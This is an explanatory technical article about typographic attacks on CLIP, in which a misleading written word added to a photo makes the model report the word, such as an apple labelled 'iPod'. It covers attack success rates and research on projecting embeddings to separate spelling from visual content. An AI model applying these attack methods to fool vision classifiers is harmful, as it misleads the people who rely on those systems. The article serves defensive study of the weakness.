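# Separating Written Words from Visual Objects in CLIP's Embedding Space

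## How CLIP compares images with words, and why text in a picture misleads it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in January 2021. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and training brings the two vectors close together when a picture and a caption match. Anyone can then sort photographs into categories just by writing down the category names. But the image network also responds to words in the picture, so a slip of paper with "iPad" on it can make CLIP classify an apple as an iPad. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to prevent this by splitting the image vector into one part that represents spelling and another that represents the rest of what the picture shows.

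Many large models that answer questions about pictures still use CLIP to process images, as Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. Those models can inherit CLIP's weakness to text in pictures.

### Two encoders, one space

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). An image encoder takes in pixels, a text encoder takes in a string of words, and each outputs a vector, its embedding. In ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions and a common choice for experiments, an embedding has 512 numbers. What counts is the direction in which it points. CLIP compares two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity,

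cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. For vectors of length 1 it is simply a · b.

The training data were 400 million images from the web with the text that accompanied them. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, computes all N² cosines between its images and its captions, and adjusts both encoders so that the N cosines between true partners go up and the rest go down. This is the "contrastive" part. For an image with embedding xᵢ and its own caption tᵢ, the loss is

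−log [ exp(cos(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(xᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ],

which is large when the image's own caption gets a low probability among the N captions on offer. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption among the N images. The number τ, the temperature, is small, and CLIP learns it along with everything else. It sets how sharply a difference in cosine becomes a difference in probability.

Nothing in this loss mentions objects. Any property of the pixels that helps to pick out the right caption will lower it.

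To classify a photograph, the user replaces the captions with category names in a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and computes the same fraction (Azuma and Matsui, 2023, *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*). The category with the highest cosine is the answer. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example pictures of the categories. The answer always comes from the user's list, even when the list fits the picture badly.

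The cosines for matching web images and captions average only a little over 0.3, so a difference of a few hundredths often determines the result. If τ is 0.01, a cosine lead of 0.05 gives odds of about 150 to 1.

### The apple with a label

Radford noticed early on that CLIP was learning to read, meaning that its image vector depends on which letters a picture contains. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) followed this up in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* by putting handwritten labels with the wrong names on common household items. Their best-known photograph shows a Granny Smith apple labeled "iPod". *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) describes the same example but gives the label as "iPad".

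The tutorial *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, for the machine-learning library AutoGluon, runs CLIP on OpenAI's photographs with six candidate categories: Granny Smith, iPod, library, pizza, toaster and dough. CLIP gives the bare apple a 99.85% probability of being a Granny Smith. When the apple has the "iPod" label on it, CLIP gives iPod 97.6% and Granny Smith 2.4%.

The apple's 2.4% is still about five hundred times what the next candidate, dough, receives. The formula also exaggerates small differences in cosine, since at a τ of 0.01, odds of 40 to 1 correspond to a gap of less than 0.04. The list had no entry for "an apple with a label on it", which is arguably the right description. So the vector still contains information about the apple, but the writing has added something that outweighs it. This matters for what follows, because splitting the vector could not recover that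 information if the encoder had discarded it.

In OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the post that announced the finding, the researchers named the trick a typographic attack. It consists in adding a misleading word to an image so that the model reports the word and not the object, and pen and paper are enough to carry it out. Two sorts of picture recur in the experiments. A labelled photo is a photograph of an object with a word added to it, by software or on a real sticker. A word image is a picture of a written word on a plain background, with no object in it at all. (Materzyńska and colleagues write "natural image with text" for the one and "synthetic image text" for the other.)

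Because applying stickers by hand is slow, Goh and colleagues also automated the attack. They pasted a word in the same eight places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images in a thousand categories, and counted how often the top answer changed to the target category. The word "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" for 95.4% of the pictures while altering under 8% of the pixels. "Shark" changed it to "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, and "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time.

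The classifier in these trials was a linear probe, a simple linear classifier that the researchers train on a model's internal vectors. CLIP's text encoder therefore played no part, and the confusion must already be present on the image side. Neither "trash" nor "meow" is the name of the category it produced, so the image vectors seem to reflect some of a written word's meaning as well as its letters.

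The effect is large on ordinary test sets too. When Azuma and Matsui added wrong category names to the images in ten standard datasets, the average accuracy of ViT-B/32 fell from 61.55% to 34.59%. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites an average drop of 26% across the 99 vision-language models in SCAM, a benchmark of real-world typographic attacks.

### Why an image encoder learns to read

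Materzyńska and colleagues suspect that this confusion comes from the training data. Text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names, so training on such pictures does little to teach a network to distinguish the word from the object.

The captions reward CLIP more directly for recognizing text. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software over LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image–caption pairs from the web, and found text in 54.6% of the images. About 61% of the captions for those images repeated at least one of the words exactly. For such pairs, CLIP can find the right caption by matching letters, whatever the picture shows.

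Lin and colleagues then painted out the text and recomputed the cosines with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The average for images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over random areas, using the shapes of text regions from other images, lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall comes from losing the words, not from damage to the picture. They also trained new CLIP models on selected parts of the collection. Models trained on images whose captions repeated the text in them became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability on ordinary image–text tasks. This is the best evidence that such captions cause CLIP to read the text in images.

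The makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP, which could already read text in images, to discard pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28, so the 54.6% figure may well overstate how common text is in unfiltered web images. OpenAI has not published its own 400 million pairs, so the explanation for the original CLIP is an inference from similar data, though a fairly safe one.

### Projecting onto a subspace and removing it

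If writing adds something to the image vector, one can hope to subtract it again. The tool for this is projection.

A subspace is a set of directions, closed under addition and scaling: a line or a plane through the origin, or the equivalent in more dimensions. To describe a subspace with k dimensions inside CLIP's 512, choose k vectors in it that each have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, and write them side by side as the columns of a 512 × k matrix U. Columns like these are orthonormal, which in symbols is UᵀU = I, where Uᵀ is U with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. For any embedding v,

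- Uᵀv gives the k coordinates of v within the subspace;
- UUᵀv is the projection of v, the point of the subspace that lies closest to v;
- v − UUᵀv is what remains once the subspace is gone.

Because the columns of U are orthonormal, the remainder is orthogonal to the projection, and removing the same subspace a second time changes nothing. With arbitrary columns, UUᵀ would stretch some directions and shrink others, which would shift the cosines for reasons unrelated to writing. k also needs to be smaller than 512. If k were 512, U would be square, and a square matrix with orthonormal columns only rotates or reflects the whole space, leaving every cosine unchanged.

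Removal shortens a vector, so one normally rescales the result to length 1 before comparing it with others. Text and image vectors both go through these steps.

### An example with four axes

Suppose that embeddings had just four entries and that each had a plain meaning. An apple with an "iPad" label, and the two category names to compare it with, might look like this:

| | apple-look | iPad-look | spelled "apple" | spelled "iPad" |
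|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photo | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Text "apple" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Text "iPad" | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

The text vectors have entries of both kinds because, in training, the caption "apple" has to match both pictures of apples and pictures containing the word "apple". All three vectors have length 1, so their cosines equal their dot products. The dot product with the photo is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for "apple" and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for "iPad". CLIP therefore labels the photo an iPad, even though the photo's apple-look entry equals the one in the text vector for "apple".

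We now remove the subspace spanned by the two spelling axes. Here U has the columns (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so removal sets the last two entries of each vector to zero. The photo becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0), or (1, 0, 0, 0) after rescaling. The text "apple" also becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), and "iPad" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The photo's cosine is now 1 with "apple" and 0 with "iPad", so the attack no longer works.

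It vanished because the example put the whole written word on the spelling axes. The "trash" and "meow" results suggest that CLIP does not confine written words to those axes. If the label also contributes some iPad-look, in the same proportion as the text "iPad" does, its contribution becomes 0.8 × (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0, 0.48, 0, 0.64). Adding the apple's own 0.6 gives a photo vector of (0.6, 0.48, 0, 0.64), again of length 1. Before any removal, its cosine with "apple" is still 0.36, while its cosine with "iPad" has risen to 0.80.

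The same removal leaves (0.6, 0.48, 0, 0), which has length 0.768. After rescaling, the cosine with "apple" is 0.6/0.768, about 0.78, and the cosine with "iPad" is 0.48/0.768, about 0.62. The classifier now gives the right answer, but part of the word's meaning remains even though the removal deleted all of its spelling. If the label were slightly more prominent, so that its contribution had length 0.86 instead of 0.8 and the apple's had length 0.51 instead of 0.6, "iPad" would still score higher after the removal.

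Deleting the iPad-look axis as well would stop the label from misleading the model, but the model would then be unable to recognise a photograph of a real iPad.

Real embeddings are harder to work with than this example because none of CLIP's 512 entries is labelled. Researchers have to find the spelling directions from data, for instance by training a projection on word images and labelled photos, and the directions they find may be only roughly right. Accuracy on labelled photos is not enough to show how cleanly a method separates spelling from appearance, since the photo with 0.48 of leftover iPad-look would count as a success. Researchers also need to test whether the visual part still works as well as the full vector for recognising objects, and whether the spelling part can be used to read words that have no accompanying picture. The example had an axis for "iPad" only because someone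 put it there, and directions found using printed English words may or may not work for a new font, a scrawl on a sticky note or a sign in Arabic.

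## Checking whether CLIP's reading depends on word meaning

Before training a projection, it helps to know how well CLIP's image encoder already separates a written word from the thing it names. No subspace could separate an image of the word "dog" from a photograph of a dog if the two had the same vector, while if their vectors had nothing in common, deleting the spelling directions would remove no information about the object. Materzyńska and colleagues ran two tests that put CLIP between these extremes. Neither test requires training, so anyone can repeat them on another model.

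### Matching photographs to word images

One test uses only CLIP's image encoder. The encoder embeds a dataset's photographs and images of its written category names. Each photograph is then assigned the category whose word image has the highest cosine similarity with it. CLIP was not trained directly on this task, because its training never compares two images with each other.

| Photographs | Word images as categories | Text as categories | Chance |
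|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 15.58% | 37.25% | 0.27% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 10.58% | 56.72% | 0.10% |

The "text as categories" column shows ordinary zero-shot classification with no template tuning. Chance accuracy is 1/365 and 1/1,000. The published table swaps these two baselines, apparently by mistake.

Matching through word images is much less accurate than ordinary classification, but its accuracy is nearly sixty times chance on Places365 and about a hundred times chance on ImageNet. The letters of "playground" do not look like a playground, so the word image's vector probably encodes some of the word's meaning, along directions shared with the vectors of playground photographs.

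Part of the score could come from CLIP matching letters with letters, since a photograph of a bakery may have "bakery" painted over the door. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, built a version of the test that reduces this risk and removes a good deal of noise. They chose 200 single-word ImageNet names, preferring categories whose photographs contain little text. They put each word on 96 background images, subtracted the vector of the same background with a scrambled patch in place of the letters, and averaged the differences. Then they subtracted the average over all 200 words, because word images that lie close to photographs in general could otherwise be the best match regardless of what the photograph showed. For each category, they averaged the vectors of about 50 photographs and subtracted the mean over all 1,000 categories.

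In a base-size CLIP, a word's direction and its category's direction had an average cosine of 0.237. When the 1,000 categories were ranked by their cosine with a word, the right one was in the top ten for 85.5% of the words and came first for at least half of them. These figures aren't comparable to the 10.58%, which concerns single photographs and every ImageNet name, however awkward. They also describe the layer just before CLIP's final linear map, not the embedding itself. The overlap is only partial, since a cosine of 0.237 is far below 1, but these figures make it hard to dismiss as an accident of signs in photographs.

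*Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) tested whether a photograph of a horse matches an image of the word "horse" because of the word's meaning or only through a loose association with words of that shape. The test used 90 object names, each paired with an unrelated word one letter away, such as "house" for "horse". In the deepest layers of a CLIP-type model with about a billion parameters, photographs had higher cosine similarity to the image of the correct word than to the image of the paired word.

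### Reading strings that mean nothing

Materzyńska and colleagues' other test uses the text encoder again. They generated 20,000 strings of three to eight random letters and made a word image of each. For each word image, they checked whether the closest match among the 20,000 typed strings was the string it showed. They did the same with 20,000 real English words, and also searched from text to image.

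| Candidates | Word image to text | Text to word image |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 real words | 76.38% | 91.46% |
| 20,000 nonsense strings | 61.77% | 79.19% |
| All 40,000 together | 60.66% | 75.97% |

CLIP gets 61.77% of these strings right, whereas chance with 20,000 candidates is 0.005%. The strings most likely never appeared in its training photographs, and they have no meaning that could link a picture to a text, so CLIP has to use the letters.

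Meaning may account for some of the gap of nearly 15 points between real words and nonsense, but the two sets also differ in other ways. The text encoder has to break an unfamiliar string into fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data, so some of the errors may arise on the text side. Many of the short nonsense strings also closely resemble one another. If the lengths are spread evenly, about 3,300 of the strings have three letters, out of only 17,576 possibilities, and a typical one differs by a single letter from a dozen others in the set. Three-letter words make up a much smaller share of an English vocabulary.

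Word familiarity does not seem to help much either. Lin and colleagues compared images of words with the same words as text and found slightly higher cosine similarities for rarer words and phrases than for common ones.

The two abilities also emerge at different times in training. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, trained several CLIP models from scratch and tested them at intervals on 3,000 captions, each paired with a matching picture and an image of the written caption. After about 200 million training samples, the models quite suddenly became able to match the image of a caption to its text, eventually with over 70% accuracy. They learned to match the image of a caption to the picture later, and with only about 10% accuracy after more than a billion samples, or 20% in a larger model. A CLIP model can therefore read fairly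 well while it is still poor at matching written words to pictures of what they describe.

Even in a fully trained CLIP, spelling affects which written words have similar vectors more than meaning does. Gjølbye and colleagues looked at a word's ten nearest neighbours among some 1,560 others. These included a chosen word one letter away 85% of the time, but a synonym only 20% of the time. (With an untrained network, the one-letter figure is 33%, simply because the pixels are so alike.) The three nearest neighbours of "porsche" are "porch", "perch" and "epoch". However, those of "germany" are "berlin", "austria" and "poland", which similar spelling can't explain.

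### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

Goh and colleagues had already found a plausible source of the overlap in single neurons, the individual units in a layer of the network. In the last convolutional layer of several CLIP image encoders, some neurons respond both to an object and to its written name. The best-known one responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to images of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues called these multimodal neurons and found them in every size of CLIP they examined.

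Such neurons also explain how the typographic attack can work. OpenAI describes a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so writing dollar signs over an image of a dog can make the model classify it as a piggy bank.

It is less clear how common multimodal neurons are. Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons and judged 76% of them interpretable, but a neuron can be interpretable without responding to writing, and they picked the article's examples by hand. They also found a handful of typographic neurons, which respond to letter patterns such as "-ing" even when the text is rotated or changes size. They suspect that these neurons help CLIP represent text it "can't fully read", which fits the result with nonsense strings rather well.

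### An interference test from psychology

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language-biased image classification*: written words and pictures do not share a semantic representation in CLIP's image encoder. They borrowed their method from research on people. People take longer to name the category of a picture when a misleading word is printed on it, and longer still when the word names something related, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. Psychologists usually explain the extra delay by supposing that words and pictures activate the same store of meanings.

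Lemesle and colleagues printed each of 150 words in red on each of 274 photographs, which gave 41,100 labelled photos. Twelve of the words name broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 name specific ones, such as "dog". ViT-B/32 then chose a label for each photo, either from the twelve broad names or from the 138 specific ones. The table shows how often this label differed from the one it chose for the same photograph without a word.

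| | Choosing a broad label | Choosing a specific label |
|---|---|---|
| Broad word on the photo | 92.77% | 41.24% |
| Specific word on the photo | 28.29% | 73.97% |

The high figures come from the familiar typographic attack, in which the printed word is one of the possible answers. The other two figures are more informative, because CLIP cannot just match the spelling when "dog" is printed on the photo and only broad labels are available. But a changed answer is weak evidence that CLIP responds to the word's meaning, because any lettering across the middle of a photograph disturbs the result. In a separate trial, printing "animal" changed 57.66% of the answers, while the invented words "atipol" and "alipil" changed 26.64% and 28.46%, and the string "mzwxnmsczp" changed 18.25%.

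The new labels are better evidence. When a specific word written on a photo changed CLIP's broad label, the new label was the right category for the word 36.30% of the time, for instance "animal" for a photo with "dog" on it. When a broad word changed a specific label, the figure was 45.70%. If the lettering had only made the answers random, we would expect about one in twelve. So the image vector of a written "dog" is somewhat similar to the text vector for "animal", though as Lemesle and colleagues point out, this need not mean that it resembles photographs of animals.

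They looked for that resemblance in two ways. First, they measured how related each printed word was to CLIP's original answer, using Word2Vec, an older language model that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Related words changed the answer no more readily than unrelated ones. Second, they computed the cosine dissimilarity, 1 minus the cosine, between every pair of 156 photographs. Without printed words, photographs of the same category formed clusters. With "animal" printed on all of them, the vectors moved closer together but the clusters kept their pattern, and printing "person" had much the same effect. Other CLIP image encoders gave similar results, including RN50x4, the model that Goh and colleagues studied most closely, so a difference between networks cannot explain the disagreement.

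### How far the findings conflict

Materzyńska and colleagues cite Lemesle and colleagues' result as consistent with their own, even though one of their tests found overlap. Differences in what each test can detect explain most of the apparent conflict.

Suppose, as in the example with four axes, that the vector of a labelled photo is a sum αo + βw, where o comes from the object and w from the written word. Let a be the cosine of the object with its own label, b that of the word with its own label, and r the cross-match between each one and the other's label, which grows as the two become more related. The object's label then scores αa + βr and the word's label αr + βb. The object's lead is

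αa − βb + (β − α)r.

When the writing dominates, β is larger than α, and a related word does slightly less harm than an unrelated one. For example, printing "cat" on a picture of a dog raises the score of "cat", but it also raises the score of "dog" a little. A model that only compares cosines need not show the human pattern even if its written words and pictures share meaning, so the Word2Vec result is weak evidence for or against shared meaning.

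The clusters are a blunt instrument for a similar reason. Assume that the written "animal" has a cosine of s with animal photographs and 0 with the others. If two photographs of the same category have a cosine of c with each other, adding the word changes their dissimilarity from 1 − c to

α²(1 − c) / (α² + β² + 2αβs).

With α = 0.6, β = 0.8 and s = 0.1, the word shrinks dissimilarities among the animal photographs to 0.33 of their original values and those among the other photographs to 0.36, a difference few people would notice in a heat map.

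Lemesle and colleagues also compared the photographs that had "animal" written on them with the plain ones. Plain animal photographs did not stand out, although on the same assumptions they should have been closer by about 0.08. This result is harder to explain away, so the overlap for individual photographs is probably smaller than 0.08. But a difference of a few hundredths can decide a ranking in CLIP, and the photo-to-word test, which CLIP gets right only about one time in ten, is a ranking.

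Lemesle and colleagues are right that CLIP represents a written word differently from the object it names. Their stronger claim, that the two share no semantic representation, goes beyond their data and does not fit the alignment that Gjølbye and colleagues measured. Multimodal neurons are consistent with the weaker claim, since two vectors can share a few active neurons and differ in most of the others.

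Written text can also have meaning in CLIP without resembling any picture. In *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, Vennam, Singh and colleagues rendered sentences as images and trained linear probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probes typically scored around 0.7 or a little higher, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes scored only about 0.6 when the letters were jumbled or when each was replaced by the letter nine places later in the alphabet.

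In experiments on colour words, it is easy to mistake a match in spelling for a match in meaning. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed CLIP pictures of colour words, such as "RED", in ink of another colour. CLIP picked the caption with the right ink colour only about 20% of the time, but about 78% of the time when the letters were scrambled into a nonword. Scrambling removes both the meaning of "red" and the spelling that the picture shared with a caption, so either loss could explain the change.

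Karki and colleagues looked for where the overlap arises by training classifiers on photographs at each layer of the network and testing them on word images, and vice versa. Recognition of photographs improved steeply from about 40% of the way through the network and recognition of written words from about 60%, but classifiers trained on one kind of image began to work on the other only after 90%. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, likewise found that vision-language models clearly distinguish written words by meaning only in the final block. They attribute most of the improvement in later layers to telling spellings apart. A projection of CLIP's output therefore has to separate words from objects at the point in the network where they overlap most.

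## Training the spelling and visual projections

Materzyńska and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged. They run its two encoders once, store the embeddings, and train a matrix W that maps each 512-number embedding to a shorter vector. They train W twice on the same data, with opposite aims. The spelling projection, which they call "learn to spell", is meant to keep information about written words and discard the rest. The visual projection, "forget to spell", is meant to keep what the picture shows and discard the words.

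Training the projections on CLIP's final embeddings takes little compute, but it cannot show which parts of the encoder process written words. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out this limitation in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*.

### Photos with unrelated words on them

The training data come in groups of five items, called tuples. One tuple might look like this:

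| Symbol | Item | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xᵢ | photo | a photograph of a beagle |
| yᵢ | class label | the text "an image of a beagle" |
| xₜ | word image | "ladder" on a white background |
| yₜ | text string | the text "ladder" |
| xᵢₜ | labelled photo | the same beagle with "ladder" written over it |

The photos and class labels come from ImageNet. In half of the tuples, the string is an English word from a list of 202,587 lowercase words of three to ten letters, which Materzyńska and colleagues split into 182,329 for training and 20,258 for validation. In the other half, the string is a random sequence of three to ten letters, so W can match it only by its spelling.

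The method depends on the word written on a photo having nothing to do with the object in it. On the web, the word "beagle" tends to appear near pictures of beagles, but in the tuples a photo of a beagle is as likely to have "ladder" written on it as "kennel", so neither the word nor the object helps identify the other. If W has to match labelled photos to the same photos without writing, it will do better the less it responds to the writing.

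Even unrelated words in a photo greatly reduce CLIP's accuracy. On the validation tuples, it classifies 56.72% of the plain photos correctly but only 33.04% of those with added text, although that text is rarely one of the thousand category names. The loss of almost 24 points is not much smaller than the 27 that Azuma and Matsui measured on other datasets with wrong category names. The visual projection therefore has to undo more than the competition between two category names.

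Materzyńska and colleagues do not describe the font, size or position of the lettering. Anyone repeating the work has to take these from the released code or choose them, and the choice probably affects the result.

### Six pairs to pull together or push apart

Training uses the same kind of loss as CLIP's own. Take a batch of N tuples and choose two of the five items, say the word images a₁, …, a_N and the strings b₁, …, b_N. W multiplies all of them, images and text alike, and the scaled cosines are

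sₘₙ = cos(Waₘ, Wbₙ) / τ.

The symmetric cross-entropy L puts these cosines into CLIP's contrastive formula and averages its two directions, picking the right string for each word image and the right word image for each string. Materzyńska and colleagues compute six losses of this kind:

| Loss | Pair | Spelling projection | Visual projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | labelled photo and plain photo | apart | together |
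| L₂ | plain photo and class label | apart | together |
| L₃ | labelled photo and text string | together | apart |
| L₄ | word image and text string | together | apart |
| L₅ | labelled photo and word image | together | apart |
| L₆ | labelled photo and class label | apart | together |

A plus sign in front of a loss pulls its pairs together, because training makes the total as small as possible. A minus sign pushes them apart. With all six terms, the two totals are

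L_spell = −L₁ − L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + L₅ − L₆ + γR(W)

L_forget = L₁ + L₂ − L₃ − L₄ − L₅ + L₆ + γR(W),

where R(W) is a penalty that keeps W close to orthogonal and γ sets its weight.

The paper explicitly matches only L₁ and L₄ to particular pairs, but the rest can be inferred from its ablations, in which the researchers trained W without some of the losses. When they added L₂ to the spelling loss, accuracy on plain photos fell from 0.17% to 0.01%, while accuracy on labelled photos barely changed. The pattern was reversed for L₆. L₂ is therefore almost certainly the loss for the plain-photo pair, and L₆ the loss for the labelled-photo pair.

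The order of L₃ and L₅ is less certain. In the visual projection, pushing with L₅ cut the rate at which labelled photos matched their word images from 21.21% to 9.14%, and adding L₃ did not lower it further. This suggests that L₅ is the loss for that pair, which is worth checking against the paper's diagram of the losses before writing code. The order affects only the final visual projection, which uses L₅ without L₃, because the final spelling projection uses both.

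### Pushing apart is not quite forgetting

Training with the minus signs can favour a W that retains some of the information it is meant to discard. If W carried no information about a pair and all the cosines in a batch of 128 were equal, the loss would be ln 128, about 4.85. Ideally, training would stop there, but because the loss is subtracted, the total keeps falling as the loss rises above 4.85. Training therefore favours a W that makes a photo *less* similar to its own class label than to the other labels. W can do this consistently only if it retains some information about what the photo shows.

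With all six losses, the spelling projection classifies 0.01% of plain photos correctly, while guessing among a thousand categories would give 0.1%. A score this far below chance is evidence that the projection still contains information about the objects, but seems to match photos with the wrong labels because of it. Materzyńska and colleagues dropped L₂ and L₆ from the final spelling projection because it scored better on reading without them, but the below-chance result is another good reason to leave them out.

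### Running the training

CLIP's encoders are no longer needed once they have embedded the five items of every tuple. Each training step draws 128 tuples, multiplies their stored embeddings by W, computes the chosen losses and adjusts W with Adam, a standard optimisation method. The learning rate starts at 0.0001 and halves every 4,000 steps. Training runs for one epoch, a single pass through the data. If that pass covers all of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photos, it takes about 10,000 steps, and the learning rate halves twice.

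A 512-to-64 matrix has only 32,768 entries, so training it takes little computing power. The batches are also far smaller than in CLIP's own training, which used 32,768 pairs at a time, according to the lecture slides *L4 CLIP to SigLIP2*. Each batch here has 128 pairs, which gives each photo 127 wrong partners.

Materzyńska and colleagues do not state the temperature τ or the initial values of W. The released CLIP models use a τ of about 0.01, which is the obvious choice for this training too.

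Even in these small batches, some image-text pairs treated as mismatches are correct matches. Among 128 random photos from 1,000 categories, about eight pairs will share a category and therefore a class label. L₂ and L₆ then treat "an image of a beagle" as the wrong text for a second beagle photo. This adds a little noise to the training of the visual projection, and a reimplementation could leave those pairs out of the sums.

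### The orthogonality penalty

The penalty is R(W) = ‖I − WWᵀ‖, with γ = 0.5. It is zero when WWᵀ is the identity matrix I, which makes sense if W has k rows and 512 columns. When the penalty is zero, the rows of W are orthonormal, so W acts as Uᵀ, and Wv gives the coordinates of an embedding v within a k-dimensional subspace. Cosines between these short vectors equal cosines between the projections in the full space, so the vectors don't need to be converted back.

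However, Materzyńska and colleagues describe the spelling matrix as 512 × 64. WWᵀ would then be a 512 × 512 matrix of rank at most 64, which cannot equal I, so the printed penalty is inconsistent with the printed shape.

This matters less than one might fear, at least if the norm is the usual Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a tall W,

‖I₅₁₂ − WWᵀ‖² = ‖I₆₄ − WᵀW‖² + 448,

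where the subscripts give the sizes of the identity matrices. The two sides are smallest for the same matrices, those with orthonormal columns. What differs is the strength of the penalty near that point. If W is off by an amount that makes ‖I₆₄ − WᵀW‖ equal to 1, the small version of the penalty rises from 0 to 1, while the large version rises from √448 to √449, an increase of about 0.02. Someone who copies the formula literally with a tall matrix gets a much weaker constraint than γ = 0.5 suggests. The safe course is to store W as 64 × 512, or to store it as 512 × 64 and use WᵀW.

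Even the strong version only penalizes deviations from orthonormality, so the rows of the trained W will be only approximately orthonormal. Before using W to remove a subspace from an embedding, one should replace its rows with exactly orthonormal rows that span the same subspace, for example with a QR decomposition.

An orthonormal W can keep some directions and discard others, but it can't weight the ones it keeps differently, so k, the number of dimensions, is unusually important.

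### 64 dimensions for spelling, 256 for vision

To choose k for the spelling projection, Materzyńska and colleagues trained W with L₄ alone for every multiple of 32 from 32 to 512 and tested how often an image of a nonsense string matched the right text. The score was highest at 64 dimensions, where W matched 87.58% of the strings correctly, compared with 61.88% for CLIP's full embedding. It fell steadily on either side of 64. At 512 it was nearly the same as CLIP's own score, because W can then only rotate or reflect the space.

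Throwing away seven-eighths of a vector improves it because a cosine depends on every direction, and most directions in CLIP's space vary for reasons unrelated to spelling. The text vector for "ladder" encodes something about ladders as well as the letters, and an image of the word shares only part of that. Dropping the unrelated directions removes noise from the comparison. *DEFTS* (2026), a paper on training classifiers from a few example photos, found a similar effect in object recognition. A classifier that used only the part of the image vector in the subspace spanned by the category names did better on several datasets than one that used the whole vector.

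Materzyńska and colleagues reasonably conclude that 64 dimensions can encode the ability to recognise written text, but the other 448 may also contain information about spelling. The sweep shows that when all directions are weighted equally, each one added beyond 64 brings in more noise than useful signal. A direction could therefore carry a fair amount of information about letters and still lower the score. The best number of dimensions also depends on the test, since 128 worked better than 64 on cropped photographs of real words.

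The visual projection has 256 dimensions. Materzyńska and colleagues chose this number because it gave the best results at matching a photo with writing on it to the same photo without writing. This is a rather weak test, because the full CLIP embedding already gets about 90% of these matches right. They also report no scores for other sizes. I am inclined to treat the spelling projection's 64 dimensions as a measured optimum and the visual projection's 256 as a reasonable setting.

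### Which losses make a difference

The table shows the ablation results for the spelling projection as percentages, with 64 dimensions throughout. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for real words and the second is for nonsense.

| Losses used | Plain photo to class label | Word image to string | Labelled photo to string |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full CLIP embedding) | 56.72 | 76.27 / 61.88 | 62.57 / 48.52 |
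| L₄ | 0.99 | 89.62 / 87.58 | 84.01 / 79.69 |
| L₄, L₅ | 0.52 | 90.88 / 87.59 | 88.81 / 83.81 |
| L₃, L₄, L₅ | 0.51 | 91.86 / 88.06 | 90.28 / 84.75 |
| L₁, L₃, L₄, L₅ (final) | 0.19 | 91.89 / 88.15 | 90.30 / 84.77 |
| L₁, L₃, L₄, L₅, L₆ | 0.17 | 89.81 / 87.49 | 87.43 / 83.51 |
| All six | 0.01 | 84.11 / 85.00 | 81.13 / 80.32 |

Most of the improvement in reading comes from L₄. Training with L₄ alone uses word images and their strings, but no photographs, and finds a subspace with far better reading scores than the full embedding, even when the word lies on top of a photograph. Adding L₅ and L₃ raises the scores by about six points on labelled photos with real words. L₁, the only pushing term in the final version, changes the reading scores by less than a tenth of a point.

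Object classification accuracy falls from 56.72% to 0.99% with L₄ alone, without any pushing. This doesn't prove that W removes the photos' content, because the class labels also pass through W, which keeps mainly their spelling. Photos and labels would stop matching even if W preserved a good deal about the photos. A classifier trained directly on the projected photos would be a fairer test.

For the visual projection, with 256 dimensions, the choice is less clear-cut. The two right-hand columns give results for real words.

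| Losses used | Plain photo to class label | Labelled photo to class label | Labelled photo to plain photo | Word image to string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full CLIP embedding) | 56.72 | 33.04 | 89.97 | 76.27 |
| L₁ | 41.30 | 34.01 | 99.02 | 2.11 |
| L₁, L₆ | 49.92 | 40.96 | 98.34 | 5.87 |
| L₁, L₂, L₆ | 51.52 | 41.39 | 97.57 | 8.47 |
| L₁, L₂, L₅, L₆ (final) | 50.37 | 40.62 | 97.84 | 1.39 |
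| L₁, L₂, L₃, L₅, L₆ | 49.68 | 40.05 | 98.01 | 0.08 |
| All six | 49.60 | 40.05 | 97.99 | 0.07 |

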